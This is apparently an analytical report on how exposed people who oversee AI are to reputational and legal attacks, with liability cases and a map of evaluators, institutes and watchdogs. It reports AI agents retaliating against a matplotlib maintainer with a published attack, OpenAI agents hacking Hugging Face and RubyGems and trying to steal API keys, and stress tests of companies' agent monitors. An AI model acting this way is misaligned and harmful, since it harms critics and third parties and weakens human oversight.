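Ars Technica had good reason to act, because invented quotations are among the most serious errors a reporter can make. The error was real and Shambaugh was right to correct it, so this was not an agent's attack on a journalist. The case is still relevant because a reputational attack can use true claims, as MJ Rathbun's partly did. An agent could check every quotation in a reporter's old articles against its source, then publish a mismatch on the day the reporter criticises its operator.

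An employer can defend its reporter against a false accusation, but if the accusation is true, it may dismiss the reporter to protect its own reputation. Someone scoring a staff reporter's *c* should therefore ask what the outlet does after a genuine mistake, as well as whether it has lawyers.

The case also shows that editing can miss errors. The story had two authors and a professional newsroom, and anyone could have checked the quotations against a public blog post. A freelancer who publishes alone has fewer chances to catch such an error, and one who makes it may stop getting commissions without any news coverage.

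### How the roles compare

The table below compares the roles using invented numbers. In this example, 1 in 1,000 published findings draws an attack, which takes 40 hours to deal with. The staff reporter's employer handles 80% of that work. In all three roles, the person also loses 1,000 hours of paid work in one attack out of 50, through dismissal or lost commissions, for an average loss of 20 hours per attack.

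| | Staff reporter | Freelancer | Research investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings a year that reject an AI-related claim (*N*) | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Hours the person spends on an attack | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Average paid work lost per attack | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Exposure per finding | 1.7 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Exposure per year (*E*) | 67 minutes | 43 minutes | 18 minutes |

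The staff reporter loses more over a year only because they publish more. The freelancer loses about twice as much per finding, which matters when deciding whether a particular story is worth the trouble. This could discourage freelancers from criticism even though their yearly exposure is lower. The investigator's figure is probably too high for a tenured professor and too low for a student who needs a first job.

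A freelancer could easily lose more to ordinary lawsuits than to all of these attacks. If the freelancer has to pay for the whole defence, a bill of $50,000 to $600,000 equals 1,000 to 12,000 hours of work at $50 an hour. If only one finding in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit, a tenth of the rate assumed for attacks, the freelancer would lose an average of 1.2 to 14.4 hours a year to lawsuits, compared with 43 minutes to attacks. By the same calculation, the investigator would lose half an hour to six hours a year to lawsuits.

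Money to protect both groups should probably go first to a contract or a fund that pays for a full legal defence. If it also pays for a lawyer's advice before anyone files a lawsuit, it would help with the threatening letters that AI agents can now produce cheaply.

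## Checking how far employers, unions and lawyers protect staff

In the earlier examples, staff editors and reporters had a *c* of 0.8, meaning that their employers took on 80% of the damage from an attack. That figure was a guess. Staff usually refuse more work than volunteers do, and attackers can often find their names just as easily, so if employers take on much less than 80%, staff may be no safer than volunteers.

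### What employers and unions can do

An employer can speak for the employee by stating that the decision followed company policy. Journalists then have someone else to call, and the employee does not have to write a rebuttal alone.

The employer can also pay for lawyers, which raises *c*. But a company's lawyers normally represent the company. The company may want a quiet settlement while the employee wants a public correction, so an employee should ask early who the lawyers represent.

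Taking names off decisions lowers *a*, but only for future refusals. Moving the employee to other work may end the harassment, but it also gives the attacker what they wanted, and someone else then has to refuse requests. The employee may also lose a job they liked.

A union mainly protects people from their own employer. Most American employees without a union contract can lose their jobs for almost any reason that isn't illegal. Union contracts usually require a good reason for dismissal and let the employee take the dispute to an outside arbitrator. These protections help most when an attack contains something true, although an arbitrator might well decide that inventing quotations is a good reason to fire a reporter. A union can't make a stranger take down a blog post.

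### What lawyers can do about an unknown operator

A legal department would probably start by asking the company that hosts the post to remove it under the host's own rules. In the US the host can usually refuse, because federal law protects it from most lawsuits over what its users publish.

The next step is to sue the operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the host, or any company that took the operator's payments, to hand over identifying records. American courts generally want some evidence for the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Even then, the records may lead only to a throwaway email address. In MJ Rathbun's case, no single model company could have given a full account of what happened.

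Finding the operator may not help much either, because defamation law covers false statements of fact. It doesn't cover accurate claims, however hostile, or most opinions, such as the opinion that a maintainer is insecure. Shambaugh didn't consider the post about him libellous. For many attack posts, these limits are a bigger obstacle than the operator's anonymity, and a larger legal budget won't remove them.

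### Dividing fault between operator and developer

Even when an AI agent's post is defamatory and its operator can be identified and located, the operator can argue that the agent acted by itself. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't specify how to divide the blame. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the division of liability for agents "the open question of the decade".

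The most detailed proposal that deals with the matplotlib case is by Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*. Yao wants courts to examine the agent's log and classify the particular step that did the harm, using four questions:

1. Had a person given the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool uses connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
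4. Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for example by harming an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

If the agent caused harm by pursuing the operator's goal in an unauthorised way, Yao compares the operator to someone who hires an independent contractor. The operator is then liable for the agent's methods only if they controlled or knowingly approved them. If the agent swapped the goal for a new one, Yao compares the agent to an employee who abandons the job to do something for themselves, which lawyers call a frolic. The operator is then no longer liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer is liable for a defective product.

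Yao treats the matplotlib attack as a mixed case because the operator had authorised the agent to fix bugs and blog about it, but the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack and published it without review. The operator's share of liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer, or whoever deployed the system, could bear most of the liability if the system let an agent publish damaging claims without a permission or review step. An operator who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode would bear more of the fault, but that wouldn't excuse a design that let the agent make up accusations.

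The facts of the case seem worse for the operator than this suggests, because the operator routinely told the agent to answer comments itself and left it running for six days after the attack. It is also hard to say whether the developer was OpenClaw's creator or one of the companies that supplied the models. Each of those companies could point out that it hadn't written the personality file or set up the blog.

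Yao would also require logs that reveal any tampering, and would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. With OpenClaw, that is probably the operator, since the logs are on the operator's machine. The rule would help a victim only after they had found the operator.

Other proposals give victims different people to sue. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer can't blame the user for failing to step in if the developer's design hid what the agent's helper programs were doing. That would do little for MJ Rathbun's operator, who could read the blog at any time. Shapira and colleagues mention that legal scholars have suggested suing developers for product liability or unjust enrichment. An unjust enrichment claim would make companies hand over profits earned unfairly at other people's expense. A developer who gives the software away has few such profits,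 although a company that charges for the model might have some.

*The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, separates responsibility for a statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce such statements. It argues that the second may fit better when no person decided what the agent would say. Canadian law may already come close to this. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, says that a claimant in Canada doesn't have to prove carelessness or intent, and that a court might find that someone who used an AI tool had contributed to the defamation. This would suit a victim better than Yao's scheme, because they wouldn't need the agent's log.

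### Suing over what AI tools repeat

A legal department may have more success against the companies whose search tools and chatbots spread an accusation. These companies have money and a known address, and they can correct an answer that thousands of people might see.

The radio host Mark Walters lost the first major American case. ChatGPT had given a journalist, Frederick Riehl, an answer that falsely implicated Walters in embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three reasons (Tedone, 2026): a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't shown any damage he could recover. Riehl, the only recipient, knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and worked out that the claim was false.

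*Starbuck v. Google* has gone further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 statements by Google's AI that he says are false, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026), but no court has yet decided whether Google is liable. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if it could possibly succeed, and the judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. One of them is that the AI's own output included an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google had also agreed, for the purposes of this motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

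Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. Adams accepted that the two letters might help Starbuck, as a public figure, to show that Google knew the statements were false, although the court hadn't seen the letters' contents. For a legal department, a dated letter listing each false claim costs little to send and could matter a great deal if the AI company does nothing.

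James Keene is also suing Google, in a federal court in Illinois. He says its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case go ahead in September, and that Keene now says the false statements continued until late that month. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026) describes an interim order of 28 May in which a Munich court held Google directly liable for an overview that wrongly accused a publishing house of running subscription scams. Google is contesting the ruling.

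The plaintiffs in these cases mostly say that the AI invented the accusation. A court could easily treat a summary that accurately reports what an agent's blog says about someone differently. In-house lawyers can therefore probably shorten an attack by getting a page removed or an AI summary corrected, but they have little chance of holding an anonymous operator liable.

### How harassed election officials have fared

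Nobody has followed a group of staff gatekeepers after attacks by AI agents. American election officials are a useful substitute, since they refuse things under public rules, work for local governments, and have faced years of abuse from people. The comparison is imperfect because about half of them are elected, so they answer to voters instead of a manager.

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) invited 8,760 officials in January and February, and 834 answered. Of these, 32% said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38% in 2025. The fall is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce. People may be behaving better, but the figure would also fall if harassed officials had left and their replacements hadn't had any trouble yet. Fewer than one in ten responded, so those who answered may also differ from those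 who didn't.

*Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and Shafer, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2024, in which more than 650 officials described how they had responded to threats and harassment. Thirty percent had reduced their contact with the public, 42% had changed policies or procedures, and 14% had considered leaving. Nearly half knew a colleague who had left over safety concerns, but this is a poor guide to how many left, because dozens of officials may know the same person.

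If large employers protect their staff, officials in large offices should cope better with harassment, and they appear to. About seven in ten officials in the largest jurisdictions reported personal harassment, compared with just over a third of all officials, yet Gronke and colleagues found that job satisfaction was highest in the largest jurisdictions. Larger offices have more full-time staff, who can share the work of dealing with abuse. These offices may also pay better, though, and a survey of current officials leaves out those who were unhappy enough to quit.

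Judging by turnover, the second problem seems serious. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* describes a dataset of 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions. Turnover, meaning the share who left over about four years, rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022, and then to 41% in 2024, according to Parks (2025), in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*. It rose especially sharply in large jurisdictions, where the satisfied officials work.

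Most of the rise in turnover came before the wave of harassment that followed the 2020 election. If turnover had kept rising after 2022 at its average pace since 2004, it would have reached about 40.2% in 2024, less than a percentage point below the actual figure. This comparison probably understates the effect of harassment, because the trend already includes the first two years after the 2020 election. Even so, harassment is unlikely to explain most departures. About four in ten officials also say they are eligible for retirement and considering it.

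Harassment seems to make people want to leave. In electionline Weekly's *From Scarcity to Safety*, researchers at the University of Missouri–St. Louis found that safety concerns and a lack of resources both made officials more likely to say they intended to go. Safety concerns especially affected the officials who felt most capable and most committed to public service. An employer that waits for its weakest staff to complain may therefore lose some of its best people first. But the researchers measured intentions, and many people who intend to quit never do.

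When officials leave, their knowledge often stays in the field. Parks reports that nearly 60% of replacements had already worked in elections in some capacity. A role that few outsiders are trained to fill would recover more slowly from departures.

### Health officials and scientists

Public health officials had a similar experience during the pandemic. Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, combined a survey of local health departments with news reports from March 2020 to January 2021. They found harassment at 57% of the departments that responded, and counted 222 officials nationally who left their posts, about 80 of them (36%) alongside reports of harassment. The method can't establish how many of those 80 would have stayed without the harassment. For some officials the employer was part of the problem, because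 they were also in conflict with the politicians who employed them.

Here too, people were already leaving for other reasons. *The Exodus Of State And Local Public Health Employees* (Leider, Castrucci and colleagues, 2023) estimates that nearly half of state and local public health agency staff left between 2017 and 2021. Most of them never announced an unpopular rule, and many left before the pandemic began.

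Surveys of officials seldom ask whether the employer helped, but a 2021 *Nature* survey asked this of scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Nogrady's *'I hope you die'* reports the results. Fifteen percent of the 321 scientists surveyed had received death threats. Of those who had experienced trolling or personal attacks, 44% never told their employer. Of those who told their employer, almost 80% found the employer very or somewhat supportive.

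Multiplying the two figures gives about 45% as the share of attacked scientists who told an employer and got support. The share is so low mainly because many didn't tell their employer. This is encouraging for employers who want to help, because setting up a clear place to report attacks costs very little. But "somewhat supportive" could mean anything from providing a lawyer to sending a kind email, and the scientists were not a random sample.

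### The Stanford Internet Observatory

An employer can pay the bills and still fail to protect the work, as happened at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the observatory at Stanford University in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. Its researchers helped run two projects that tracked false claims, one about the 2020 election and one about vaccines. Critics accused them of helping the government censor people.

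Both the university and individuals came under pressure. A US House committee demanded documents, and private claimants filed lawsuits. Stamos stepped down as director in late 2023. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed research manager Renée DiResta's contract and that other staff were being told to look for new jobs. It also reported that the legal fees had reached millions of dollars.

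Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, though the observatory's work on elections largely ended. It said that work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership, that the founding grants were running out, and that it was deeply concerned about lawsuits and investigations that discouraged research. Funding may well have been a real problem, but new donors are harder to find for a programme under investigation, so the financial and political explanations overlap.

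The researchers won in court. The lawsuit over these two projects, which DiResta wrote about in July 2026, was dismissed more than two years after she lost her job. For legal fees alone, *c* was probably close to 1, but it was close to zero for jobs, because nobody else can lose a job on an employee's behalf.

One possible reading of the case is that institutions withstand ordinary attacks well and only an extraordinary campaign defeats them. Very few attackers can issue a congressional subpoena, and an anonymous agent's blog post would have caused Stanford's lawyers little trouble. The University of Washington, a partner in the election project, also faced demands from Congress and kept its research centre open.

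An institution may instead give attackers a single target to pressure. Nobody could have closed matplotlib by pressuring Shambaugh, who was one volunteer among several. But a university or government department has donors, budgets and other programmes to protect, and may decide that one small team isn't worth the trouble. The same could happen to government AI evaluators. An agent could add to this pressure with little effort by sending tailored complaints to every trustee and funder.

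Each reading seems right for attacks of a different size. Employers help staff most when the attack is too small to threaten the employer itself.

### A defensible range for *c*

The *Nature* figures allow a rough estimate of *c* for an ordinary attack on a member of staff, assuming a supportive employer absorbs 80% of the damage and an unsupportive one absorbs none. If 56% of people tell their employer and 80% of those get support, *c* averages about 0.36. If everyone told their employer and the same share got support, it would average about 0.64.

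These figures leave out the risk of losing the job. The earlier example of a staff reporter assumed a 1-in-50 chance of job loss, which added an average of 20 hours to the 40 needed to deal with an attack. The employer bears none of those 20 hours.

| Situation | Value of *c* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, employer's support untested | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| The same, including a 1-in-50 risk of losing the job | 0.25 to 0.45 |
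| Employer has recently backed someone fully in a similar case | Up to 0.8 |
| Campaign against the institution itself | Near 1 for legal fees, near 0 for lost jobs |

The last row needs two values because their average would not match anyone's experience. For a role that faces such campaigns, a scorer should separately record the yearly chance of losing the post.

The lower range for *c* changes the first invented comparison between a staff editor and a volunteer maintainer. With a *c* of 0.8, the editor lost 8 hours a year and the maintainer lost 20. With a *c* of 0.35 to 0.65 and every other number unchanged, the editor loses 14 to 26 hours. The editor is safer than the maintainer only if the employer absorbs more than half of the damage.

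## Mapping who carries out the oversight of AI

Some of the work of checking AI companies depends on so few people that one resignation could stop it. Mapping who does each job shows which jobs are this vulnerable.

### How to build the map

1. List the oversight functions, which are the distinct jobs in checking AI systems or their makers. Two jobs are distinct if one could stop while the other carried on. Testing a model before release and recording incidents afterwards count separately, even if one organisation does both.

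2. Find out who does each job by looking at the latest finished piece of work and who signed it. Mission statements are less reliable, because organisations include work they only hope to do.

3. Count the people who did that piece of work and, separately, the colleagues who could have done it. An organisation's total headcount also includes accountants and recruiters.

4. Write down who pays, and whether the company under scrutiny could cut off the money or the access.

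5. Check whether outsiders can name the people doing the work, and who would pay for their lawyers.

6. Name a possible replacement, then check that the replacement isn't already busy elsewhere on the map.

A map of AI oversight can mark each function that only one to five people carry out. The cut-off is arbitrary, but one resignation from a team that small removes at least a fifth of its members. A complete map would also include conference review of AI safety papers, which thousands of reviewers share.

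### Outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff by name, besides its leaders and policy staff. Business Insider put the team at 35 in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article.

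Donors provide most of METR's money, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the shortage is of people, not money. She has an obvious reason to say this, since METR was hiring, but it was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to fill its posts. More donations would therefore do little to replace an experienced researcher quickly.

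Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming, lists 36 staff, 27 of them technical, in addition to its directors and advisers. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public mission. It attributed the change partly to growing market demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026), and set up a separate team to build monitoring products. If AI companies become important customers, they could hurt Apollo by taking their business elsewhere. METR is less exposed to that kind of pressure, although it would miss the free access if companies withdrew it.

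METR and Apollo employ about 70 people between them, but a given project may occupy only one or two. In March, METR reported that a single employee had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Other METR staff could probably have done this work, so losing the person who did it would be more likely to delay the next test than to prevent it.

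In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, announced on 16 November, Apollo Research describes placing six evaluators at OpenAI for four months, where they examined training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. Before that, outside testing could be very short. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them.

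AI companies control outside testers' access, so outside testing can stop without anyone resigning. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood later investigated the agents' behaviour. A commenter on their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, praised the investigators but argued that nobody should call the work truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

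METR has asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists its requests to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, which would occupy several people it also needs for testing new models.

The evaluator METR reported in August that someone had stolen a key for using public AI models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Neither incident was a reputational attack, but an evaluator holds confidential information about several companies, so an attacker who got in could find a great deal to publish.

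### Government institutes and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest government testing team with published figures. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before companies release them. Its public description names the leaders and advisers but not the testers, so an AI agent looking for someone to blame would find the chief scientist before the person who ran the test. Testers are civil servants, so government lawyers would normally defend them if someone sued over their work.

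The American counterpart is in a much worse position. It is part of the Commerce Department and recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's document of the same name describes the center's main work as voluntary agreements with AI developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls CAISI tiny and puts its budget at $10 million a year. At METR's top salary, that would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computers. Government salaries are lower, but that makes it harder for CAISI to compete for the same researchers.

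In April CAISSI hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. Other staff have left too. In June a Republican senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISSI Letter* (2026)), and by November the centre had stopped publishing them.

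Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Supporters of the arrangement say it could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings. Either way, counting staff isn't enough to assess oversight, because a team can keep its staff and still stop doing the part of the job that the public relies on.

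The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models from the companies that make them, and to fine those that break the rules.

Its published staff numbers vary because they count different groups:

- The whole office has more than 140 staff, and its AI safety unit more than 40, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which quotes the responsible commissioner's reply to a member of the European Parliament.
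- The unit that evaluates models had 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. This is probably the same safety unit on a different count.
- The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The last figure is the most useful for the map, because these two units do the enforcement. More staff may be coming. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of about 40 posts during 2027, if the budget allows. The contracts last one year at first and six at most, so staff will eventually have to leave or find a different kind of post.

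With all 40, the two units would have about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The EU AI Office has also been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no lead scientific adviser well after applications had closed. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

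Private organisations do some of the office's technical work. METR has a contract to advise it on loss of control. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. The charity describes a $500,000 grant for the nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and a $200,000 grant for similar work by Apart Research. Other organisations could take over these tests, but not the Commission's power to demand access to a model or impose a fine.

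The office's staff have unusually good legal protection on paper. EU staff rules require the Union to assist employees, including contract staff, in proceedings against anyone who threatens, insults or defames them because of their duties. Few other people on the map are explicitly promised help with defamation.

### Recording incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by a small nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Its entry on the matplotlib attack groups six reports, including Shambaugh's post. The entry's title says the agent "allegedly" published its accusations, a sensible precaution for a small organisation writing about people and companies that could sue.

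The editors are gatekeepers too, since they decide which claims about AI systems enter the record. A company or an agent's operator could object to an entry and try to discredit the editor who approved it. If the editors left, past entries would survive because anyone can download the complete database, but new incidents would wait in the queue until someone else learned the rules and had time to apply them.

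The OECD runs a separate monitor that finds incidents by sorting news stories automatically. It needs fewer human decisions and has the backing of the OECD's member governments, but it can only partly replace the database because it won't find incidents that no journalist has covered.

In April 2026, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote in *Scheming in the wild* that "no actor currently monitors real-world scheming incidents across all AI models". They give two reasons why existing incident catalogues don't fill the gap. The catalogues are more likely to include incidents that make good news stories, such as a death, than technical ones, such as an agent deceiving its user about a deleted file. They can also take months to add a report. Even the AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from 2 to 15 days, would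 be too long in an emergency that required action within hours.

The researchers could not find anyone watching all companies' models for scheming, although AI companies monitor their own models and the catalogues include some cases. Their own study searched five months of public posts on X for scheming by any company's models. An outsider could repeat it, since it requires neither secret information nor a company's permission. But continuing the work after the study ended would require somebody to run the search every day, check the results and tell a government or a developer when something looked serious.

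Three people have shown they can perform this function, but as of April nobody was doing it continuously. Losing one of them would set back a service that doesn't exist yet, and the loss would be easy to overlook because no current work would stop.

### How five people traced the RubyGems attack

RubyGems is the main public library of ready-made code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. The RubyGems team removed more than 500 of them and closed the site to new users for four days. A member of its security team called the uploads a major malicious attack.

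Security companies examined the packages at the time but couldn't explain them. The code was collecting public information from the websites of British local councils. The Hacker News had found the attackers' goal unclear in May, as it notes in *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's own internal agents had uploaded the packages, probably while trying to look up information on the web. The agents had also run their own code on RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages. They had tried to use a previously unreported flaw to steal users' API keys, which work like passwords for programs.

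The authors relied entirely on the public packages for their analysis, though they also talked to the people who run the two sites. Their argument has three parts:

1. An AI wrote the packages. The AI detector Pangram rated the ones they tested as 100% AI-generated.

2. The agents labelled themselves. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", fifteen packages gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai".

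3. The agents behaved like a group that the authors had already traced to OpenAI, which had taken over a German wiki in May and used it as a message board. Agents that returned to RubyGems in June opened 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Across the whole campaign, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had also used heavily.

The labels alone would be weak evidence, because anyone can type "oai" into a package name. The shared files are much stronger evidence, because an impostor would have needed to know which documents the wiki agents had been reading. The conclusion therefore depends on the earlier finding about the wiki. Only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, so the analysis could not establish why the agents chose this method or whether they obtained any keys.

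Jonas Wiedermann-Möller discovered that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Alicja Piecha, who coordinates Swarmchasers, a community that looks for such agents, had separately begun analysing the uploads. Kitts and colleagues didn't know about her analysis until they had published theirs.

Five named people did this work, and two of the efforts were independent of each other. If the three authors had given up, Piecha or someone in her community might well have reached the same conclusion later. But the delay could have mattered, because the agents returned to RubyGems twice after the first wave, in late May and in June, while nobody outside OpenAI knew whose they were.

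All five are also easy to find. If they accuse a large AI company of an undisclosed attack and get even one detail wrong, they risk a lawyer's letter, and the report shows no employer or publisher that would answer it for them. Their best protection is probably evidence that anyone can check, as with the invented references at ICLR.

### Tracking promises and the OpenAI subpoenas

AI companies have published policies on how they will test their models and when they will hold one back. METR lists these policies and describes what they have in common, most recently in December 2025. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, watches for companies that break their commitments or quietly change them.

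In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which the recipient can challenge in court but can't ignore. NBC News reported in October that seven groups had received one. The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its plan to change from a company controlled by a nonprofit into a more conventional business.

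Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three employees, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home during dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and had campaigned for SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety information. Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about that law.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Musk was suing the company for his own financial benefit and that several organisations had joined the campaign against its restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk didn't fund them.

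Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk's money, especially to a group that had filed a brief in the case. It is less convincing for messages about a state safety law. It also doesn't explain why the subpoena, according to Johnston, required The Midas Project to list everyone it had talked to about the restructuring, even though the group had taken no part in the lawsuit.

Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project against claims over its publications, and that one had cited the dispute with OpenAI. A watchdog without this insurance risks its own money on each accusation. A lawyer at a three-person group also can't answer a long list of demands without neglecting other work. But the subpoenas didn't silence either group, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Calvin told his story publicly.

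The subpoenas show how little it takes to burden an organisation of this size, although people sent them and a subpoena isn't a reputational attack. A company with thousands of employees could assign the same demand to its legal department and carry on. If an AI agent's false accusations frightened off an insurer in the same way, a watchdog could lose its insurance without a court case.

### Reading safety reports and reporting the news

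When companies release a major model, they usually publish a long report on its safety tests. Somebody outside the company has to read it closely enough to notice a missing test or a conclusion that the results don't support.

By agreement with Anthropic, METR reviews the company's reports on the risks of its models, and it published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report came out on 20 October and 5 November, so other readers had to wait months for METR's opinion of a model that people might already be using. OpenAI has had no comparable series of METR reviews.

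A few independent writers quickly review the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, often publishes a long commentary within days of a release. He works under his own name and largely alone. The reports are public, but few people have both the expertise to assess them and several free days whenever a company releases a model.

Even a careful reader depends on what the company chose to write down. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, argues that outsiders learned about serious failures inside OpenAI only because its agents happened to hack another company. The argument overlooks traces on RubyGems that had been public since May, but nobody had publicly connected them to OpenAI by July, so it fairly described what readers knew at the time.

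Journalists bring such findings to people who would never read a technical report. The Wall Street Journal first reported the RubyGems findings, and the Associated Press revealed CAISSI's new arrangement with the White House. Many newsrooms now cover AI, so another reporter can usually pick up a subject when one leaves it. Confidential sources are harder to replace, because the former officials who talked to the Associated Press may not trust its next reporter.

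### Safety staff inside AI companies

Employees can see tests and arguments that never reach a published report. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

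No reputational attack caused his departure, but the case shows how much of a company's public account of its safety can pass through one person. Someone in that job has to collect results from many teams, decide which ones outsiders need to know about, and argue with colleagues who want a shorter or more favorable report.

OpenAI has ample money and can appoint a successor from its own staff much faster than METR can find another researcher, so the reports will probably keep appearing on time. Readers outside the company will find it harder to tell whether the reports stay as frank, because they can't see what the previous author would have insisted on including. The oversight could therefore be lost without any visible gap in the reports.

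Other employees can also speak up. In July more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might be moving faster than humans can control. Joshua Achiam, then a team leader at OpenAI, publicly criticised the subpoenas in 2025, acknowledging that doing so might put his career at risk. The EU AI Office now runs a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report illegal conduct. These ways of speaking up help when someone has a particular wrong to report, but they don't replace a person whose daily job is to decide what the public gets to read.

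### The completed map

The headcounts below are the latest available for each organisation, and "probably" marks those that are estimates. The legal cover entries show who would normally pay, so a team should check its own contract or policy before relying on them.

| Function | Who does it | People | Money | Outsiders can name them | Legal cover | Possible replacement | One to five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
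| Testing models from outside | METR, Apollo Research | 35 and 36, including operations | Donations; Apollo is also a business | Yes | Their organisations | Each other, the UK institute | No |
| Stress-testing companies' internal monitoring | METR, Redwood Research | 1 or 2 at a time | Mostly donations | Often | Their organisations | Colleagues, Apollo's evaluators | **Yes** |
| Testing for the UK government | AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Leaders only | Government | None of the same size | No |
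| Testing for the US government | CAISSI | Small team | $10 million a year | Mainly leaders | Government | UK institute, in part | Unlikely |
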